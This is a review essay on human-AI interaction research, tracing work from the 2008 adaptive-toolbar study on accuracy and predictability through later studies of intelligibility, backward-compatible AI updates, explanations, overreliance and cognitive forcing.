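In the 2008 study, Gajos and colleagues concluded fairly cautiously that learning algorithms might improve satisfaction "in certain cases", and that improving either accuracy or predictability "cannot fully offset the losses to the other". The second conclusion holds for the ratings as a whole, since accuracy did more for usefulness and predictability did more for people's sense of what the toolbar would do. It holds less well for the feeling of control, which was about the same with the accurate random toolbar (4.27) as with the less accurate predictable one (4.41).

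In their summary for artificial intelligence researchers that year, they concluded more boldly that users "may be willing to sacrifice predictability" for a large enough gain in accuracy. The study does not quite show this, because participants rated each toolbar separately and the paper reports no choice between them. Participants rated their satisfaction at 4.64 for the accurate random toolbar and 4.41 for the less accurate predictable one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The stronger evidence is that they worked faster with the accurate toolbar and found it more useful.

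*Say It or Grab It?* (2026), a paper on mixed reality, cites the group's work as evidence that both perceived benefit and performance depend largely on accuracy and predictability, but the 2008 study found an effect on performance only for accuracy.

### Later tests

Findlater and McGrenere, whose adaptive menus had done poorly in 2004, tested split menus again in 2008 on small and desktop-sized screens. They used the same selections in every condition and adjusted the software's predictions to set their accuracy, which avoided the problem with the 2006 experiment. According to Findlater and Gajos, the adaptive menus improved speed and satisfaction more on the small screen, where finding an item the ordinary way took more effort.

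The study also found that people with highly accurate menus worked efficiently but were less aware of the features they had not used. A follow-up study found that high accuracy also hurt performance on new tasks. The 2008 toolbar study could not have detected this, because participants were always told which button to find.

Another way to limit disruption is to leave every item where it is. In her 2009 dissertation, *Supporting feature awareness and improving performance with personalized graphical user interfaces*, Findlater tested menus in which the items people are most likely to choose appear immediately and the rest fade in. People were faster with these menus than with ordinary ones, and they did not have to check a second place, as they do with the split interface. *Adapting User Interfaces with Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) still describes adaptive menus as an open question,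 noting that unexpected changes can temporarily slow people down and may lead them to reject the adaptation.

The largest test of the split interface was an online experiment with 16,373 volunteers. Gajos and Chauncey (2017), in *The Influence of Personality Traits and Cognitive Load*, gave everyone a toolbar that held the six most recently added buttons and was 50 percent accurate. They asked people to remember up to six letters and numbers while using it, to see whether this left too little attention for the toolbar. Utilization was almost the same with nothing to remember (80.8 percent) as with six symbols (78.9 percent).

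Personality mattered more. Among the 4,866 people who answered enough of the personality questions, those who most enjoyed demanding mental activity used the toolbar 81.6 percent of the time when it could help, compared with 70.6 percent for those who enjoyed it least. The most introverted people used it 82.9 percent of the time and the most extraverted 76.1 percent. Gajos and Chauncey concluded that adaptive interfaces do not help everyone equally. Utilization also varied considerably between people using the same toolbar, which is a reason not to treat it as a measure of trust. Because everyone had the same rule, the experiment could not show whether some people need predictability more than others.

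How easily people can correct the software may also matter. *Automation Accuracy Is Good, but High Controllability May Be Better* describes an experiment in which 750 people could adjust an automated tool's results by hand. When adjustment was easy, their satisfaction stayed the same even at very low accuracy. The participants played a game instead of using a toolbar, but the result fits the good ratings for the split interface, which always left people another way to reach a button.

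A more recent experiment varied the predictability of a program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, showed people 20 examples of its decisions and asked them to predict its decisions on new sentences. Some people had a version with random noise added to its scores. The noise made their predictions worse, but they did not rate the program as less predictable.

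In 2008, by contrast, people had noticed when the toolbar was random. This may be because they tried both kinds of toolbar, while each person in the newer experiment saw only one version of the program. Each noisy version also had only 25 users, so the experiment could have missed a modest drop in the ratings. Still, the newer experiment suggests that people can overestimate how well they understand a system. Gajos and colleagues had asked people how predictable the toolbar was but had not asked them to predict what it would show, partly because they worried that asking for predictions might affect performance. Their only evidence of how well people could predict the toolbar came from the small eye-tracking sample.

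Schuff and colleagues also found that people who trusted the program more tended to be worse at predicting its decisions. Half of the decisions in the examples were wrong, so people who understood the program had good reason to distrust it.

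## Later work on explanation, reliance and AI updates

The toolbar study left designers with a problem, because the learning algorithms that could make a toolbar more accurate would often make it harder to follow. In *Usable AI* (2008), a position paper for a workshop at the same conference, Gajos and Weld challenged AI researchers to develop algorithms that seem more predictable to users but stay accurate. They wrote that people strongly expect software to behave predictably and often want an explanation when it recommends something. If it can't always be accurate, people may also want to know how confident it is.

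An interface can seem more predictable than it is. This hardly matters for a toolbar, but a doctor who wrongly thinks she understands a diagnostic program may accept bad advice from it. Weld and Gajos, who was by then at Harvard, both went on to study programs that give advice.

### What makes a system intelligible

In an interview with Tucker Davey for the Future of Life Institute, *Explainable AI* (2017), Weld called understanding and trusting machines "the key problem to solve" in AI safety. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) defined a model as intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how changing an input would change its output, and can reliably adjust that relationship. For example, someone who understands a bank's lending program should be able to tell whether a higher income would have turned a refusal into a loan.

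This is easier than predicting the output itself. A program that judges reviews by adding up weights for thousands of words is too large for anyone to work through in their head, but a person can look up one word's weight and see what removing that word would do. The second half of the definition goes beyond predictability as the 2008 study defined it, since people in that experiment could not change the toolbar's rule.

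Weld and Bansal argued that intelligibility can still be necessary when a program is highly accurate. Its developers may have given it an objective that omits something important, and a program that does well on test data may do badly once conditions change. Their main example is a model that Caruana and colleagues trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The model treated a history of asthma as lowering the risk, probably because doctors had treated the asthma patients in the data quickly and aggressively, so those patients did better. Despite its high accuracy on the test data, the model would have badly underestimated the danger to an asthma patient who had not had that care.

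Caruana and colleagues could spot the mistake because of the kind of model they used, which adds up separate effects:

risk score = baseline + effect of each feature + joint effect of each pair of features

A doctor can look at a graph of each effect, see that the one for asthma slopes the wrong way, and set it to zero. The developers could also add a feature for whether the patient had recently seen a lung specialist and retrain the model. With a moderate number of meaningful features, such models do about as well as neural networks. They do much worse on images, sound and text, which can involve millions of features. Even with 50 features, a doctor would have 1,225 possible pairs to inspect.

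The alternative is to keep the complex model and explain it with a simpler one. A program called LIME does this for one decision at a time. It makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the complex model's output for each, and fits a simple model to those outputs. The simple model is easy to understand because it leaves things out, so users can't be sure it includes everything that matters. Weld and Bansal proposed letting users ask follow-up questions. For example, someone who suspects that an image classifier recognized a fish by its background could erase the background and try again. They sketched such a dialogue but did not test whether it helped.

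This approach makes control harder. A doctor can correct the pneumonia model directly, but there is no general way to turn a correction to a simplified explanation into a correction to the complex model behind it. In the 2017 interview, Weld had suggested a cruder form of control, where an AI system would carry out familiar actions by itself but ask a person before trying an unusual plan.

Weld had warned in 2003 that adaptive interfaces could take control away from users. His work on intelligibility shares a theme with the interface research, but is not documented as a continuation of it. Weld and Bansal cite none of the interface experiments that Gajos led. Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, cite the 2006 and 2008 experiments in the same paragraph as Weld and Bansal's paper, but as research on a different subject. Weld came closest to connecting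 the two lines of work in the abstract of an undated talk, *Intelligence Augmentation*. He listed inexplicable behavior among the problems AI creates for interface design and described "adaptive interfaces that let users control and verify their behavior", without mentioning SUPPLE or the toolbar.

### When an update makes a good system worse to use

Amershi and colleagues condensed more than 150 recommendations into 18 guidelines and had 49 design practitioners try them on 20 products. One guideline is to "update and adapt cautiously". A practitioner who had been looking at tennis balls on a shopping site clicked on one camera, and all the recommendations changed to electronics.

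Users could at least see that change, but a program that gives advice may look the same after an update while making different mistakes. Weld studied this with Bansal, Besmira Nushi and others in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) and a shorter workshop paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). They imagined a doctor who has learned that she can trust a program's predictions about elderly patients. An update raises the program's accuracy from 95 to 98 percent but introduces mistakes on elderly patients, and she continues to trust those predictions.

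An invented example shows how a more accurate update can make the user and system do worse together. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases, and its user knows which 80 they are. She handles the other 20 alone and gets 14 right, so together they get 94 right. An updated version is right in 90 cases, but 8 of its 10 mistakes fall among the 80 she trusts. If her habits stay the same, they now get 72 + 14 = 86 right. The updated version is also right in 18 of the 20 cases she handles alone, but she ignores its advice there.

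Suppose the developer could instead have released a version that is right in only 85 cases, including all of the original 80. The last column of the table assumes that the user eventually learns exactly where the new version fails.

| Version | Right by itself | With the user's old habits | After relearning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 80 | 94 | – |
| Update with no new mistakes | 85 | 94 | 95.5 |
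| Update with 8 new mistakes | 90 | 86 | 97 |

The more accurate update is better in the long run, provided the user finds out what has changed and her mistakes in the meantime are not too serious.

Bansal and colleagues measure this kind of disruption with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

The more accurate update in the example scores 72 ÷ 80 = 0.9, and the more cautious one scores 1. The score counts every case the old version got right, whether or not a particular user trusted it there, because a developer with many users usually can't track what each has learned.

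To see how people react to updates, the researchers built a game in which paid online workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from a program called Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. Workers could also have the correct answer computed for them, but this earned nothing. The researchers assigned the correct answers at random, so nobody could get better at judging the objects. Workers could only learn to predict when Marvin would be wrong, such as on objects that were both blue and square.

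Each game had 150 objects, and halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 85 percent. Some workers got a compatible update, which kept Marvin's mistakes within the old pattern, for example only on small blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, after which Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right. The compatible update improved workers' results, while the incompatible one left them worse off than if there had been no update, though their results steadied as they learned the new pattern. These workers saw the outcome of each decision immediately, but a doctor might wait weeks to learn that a prediction was wrong, so her old habits could last much longer.

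The researchers also checked whether ordinary retraining produces compatible updates. They trained two types of classifier on data about repeat offending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, first with 200 examples and then with 5,000. The larger training set always improved performance, but compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. This is a drastic increase in training data, so a routine update would probably cause less disruption than these scores suggest.

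Their remedy is to penalize new mistakes during training:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

If λ is 1, a case that the old version got right counts twice. In their tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of performance, but high compatibility required a larger loss. The formula has the same structure as SUPPLE's penalty for making a new interface differ from a familiar one, but SUPPLE's penalty applies to every difference, while this one does not penalize the new version for correcting old mistakes. The researchers also tried training the new version to imitate the old one's answers, but this also taught it the old mistakes.

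*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the method to individual users, though the gains varied widely among them. The idea also appears in Microsoft's practical advice for designers. Under *Guideline 14*, developers should avoid new errors on tasks where the system previously did well, and use software tools to check for them.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Users might not need to memorize where a system fails if an explanation could expose each mistake as it happened. In several early studies, people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. But the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people and would have done better alone than the two did together, so explanations could raise people's scores just by persuading them to agree with the AI more often.

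*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which Weld co-authored, removed this advantage by using AI systems about as accurate as people. In its experiments, 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted the most influential words in a review or gave a short written argument for a logic question.

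On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time. With the AI's recommendation and confidence, they were right 89 percent of the time, better than people or the AI alone. Adding highlights explaining the recommended answer gave 88 percent, not a significant change. The other two tasks also showed no significant benefit from explanations.

Two effects largely canceled out in the averages. Explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions it made them less accurate when the AI was wrong. Weld and Bansal had noted in 2018 that, in earlier psychological research, explaining a claim made people more inclined to believe it. On the book reviews, though, explanations helped even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily spot those mistakes and had learned to be wary.

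The researchers tried to reduce misplaced trust by having the AI present evidence for both answers when its confidence was low. People then agreed with its doubtful recommendations less often, but distrusting a recommendation didn't tell them the right answer, and their final accuracy did not significantly improve. In the beer task, 70 percent of participants who saw explanations of this kind written by a person found the AI's help useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its confidence. Similarly, in the toolbar study, the predictable version gave people a stronger feeling of control but did not make them faster.

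These experiments used language models much weaker than today's, but better explanations would not necessarily have changed the results. People wrote all the explanations for the logic questions, and for the reviews, human explanations did no better than automatic ones. A modern chatbot can produce a fluent argument for almost any answer, which might make its mistakes more convincing.

### Making people think before they accept advice

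In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos suspected that people rarely study individual explanations and instead follow or ignore the AI based on a general impression of its competence. The researchers therefore tried "cognitive forcing", a method from medicine that interrupts quick judgments to make people think.

Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. In the simple designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately, and one of these designs also warned people when the AI was unsure. In the forcing designs, people had to decide for themselves before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. Some people had no AI help.

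The results for choosing the ingredient to remove were:

| Measure | Simple explanation | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |

Forcing people to think significantly reduced overreliance, but people did much better with no AI at all on the questions the AI got wrong. Forcing also didn't improve overall results. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people were about 67 percent accurate with forcing, compared with about 72 percent with simple explanations, apparently because they made less use of its good suggestions.

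People also found the forcing designs more complex. Those who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, which is a reason to be careful with satisfaction ratings like those in the toolbar experiments. When the AI was wrong on the harder task of choosing both the ingredient and its best replacement, forcing significantly helped only people who enjoy demanding mental activity. Gajos and Chauncey had found that such people used an adaptive toolbar more.

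### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) argued that the results were mixed because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person check whether the answer is right. Suppose an AI system reports that a maze has a way through. Checking this unaided means solving the maze, but if the system draws the path, anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Highlighted words in a review do not let the reader check the AI's judgment in this way. They may accurately show why the AI judged the review to be positive, while the sentence that makes it negative is somewhere else.

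Even in the maze, a person can only partly check the answer, since a bad path doesn't prove that there is no good one. Some questions allow almost no checking. For example, a list of the factors behind a prediction that someone will commit another crime doesn't show whether they will.

Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well or nearly as well without the explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, so the theory needs experiments that classify them in advance. They proposed one in which an AI picks the nearest of three exits from a maze. They predicted that showing the path to one exit would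 not help, but showing the shortest paths to all three would.

Fok and Weld also questioned the usual definition of overreliance as accepting advice that turns out to be wrong. If a person is right 60 percent of the time and an AI system is right 99.999 percent of the time, following the system is sensible even when it fails. They preferred to ask whether the person relied on whichever was more likely to be right. By that standard, people in the toolbar study behaved sensibly when they looked at the more accurate toolbar more often.

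### Where the toolbar comparison breaks down

People using the toolbar could see at once whether it had the button they needed, so they could hardly accept a wrong suggestion without noticing. This may be why accuracy mattered more than predictability in 2008, since people who can easily check every suggestion have little need to predict which ones will be bad.

Someone using a medical or lending program often has no such check, and a mistake can do serious harm. The game with Marvin is closer to this situation, because workers could not tell whether advice was right before accepting it. At 80 percent accuracy, a worker who always accepted the advice would have earned nothing on average, since four gains of 4 cents only cover one loss of 16. If Marvin's mistakes had been random, no strategy could have done better. A worker who knew exactly when Marvin failed would have averaged about 3 cents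 per object. The researchers chose the payments to produce this effect, so the game can't show how much predictability is worth in a hospital or a bank. But Marvin was equally accurate for both workers, so the difference in their earnings came entirely from the ability to predict its mistakes.
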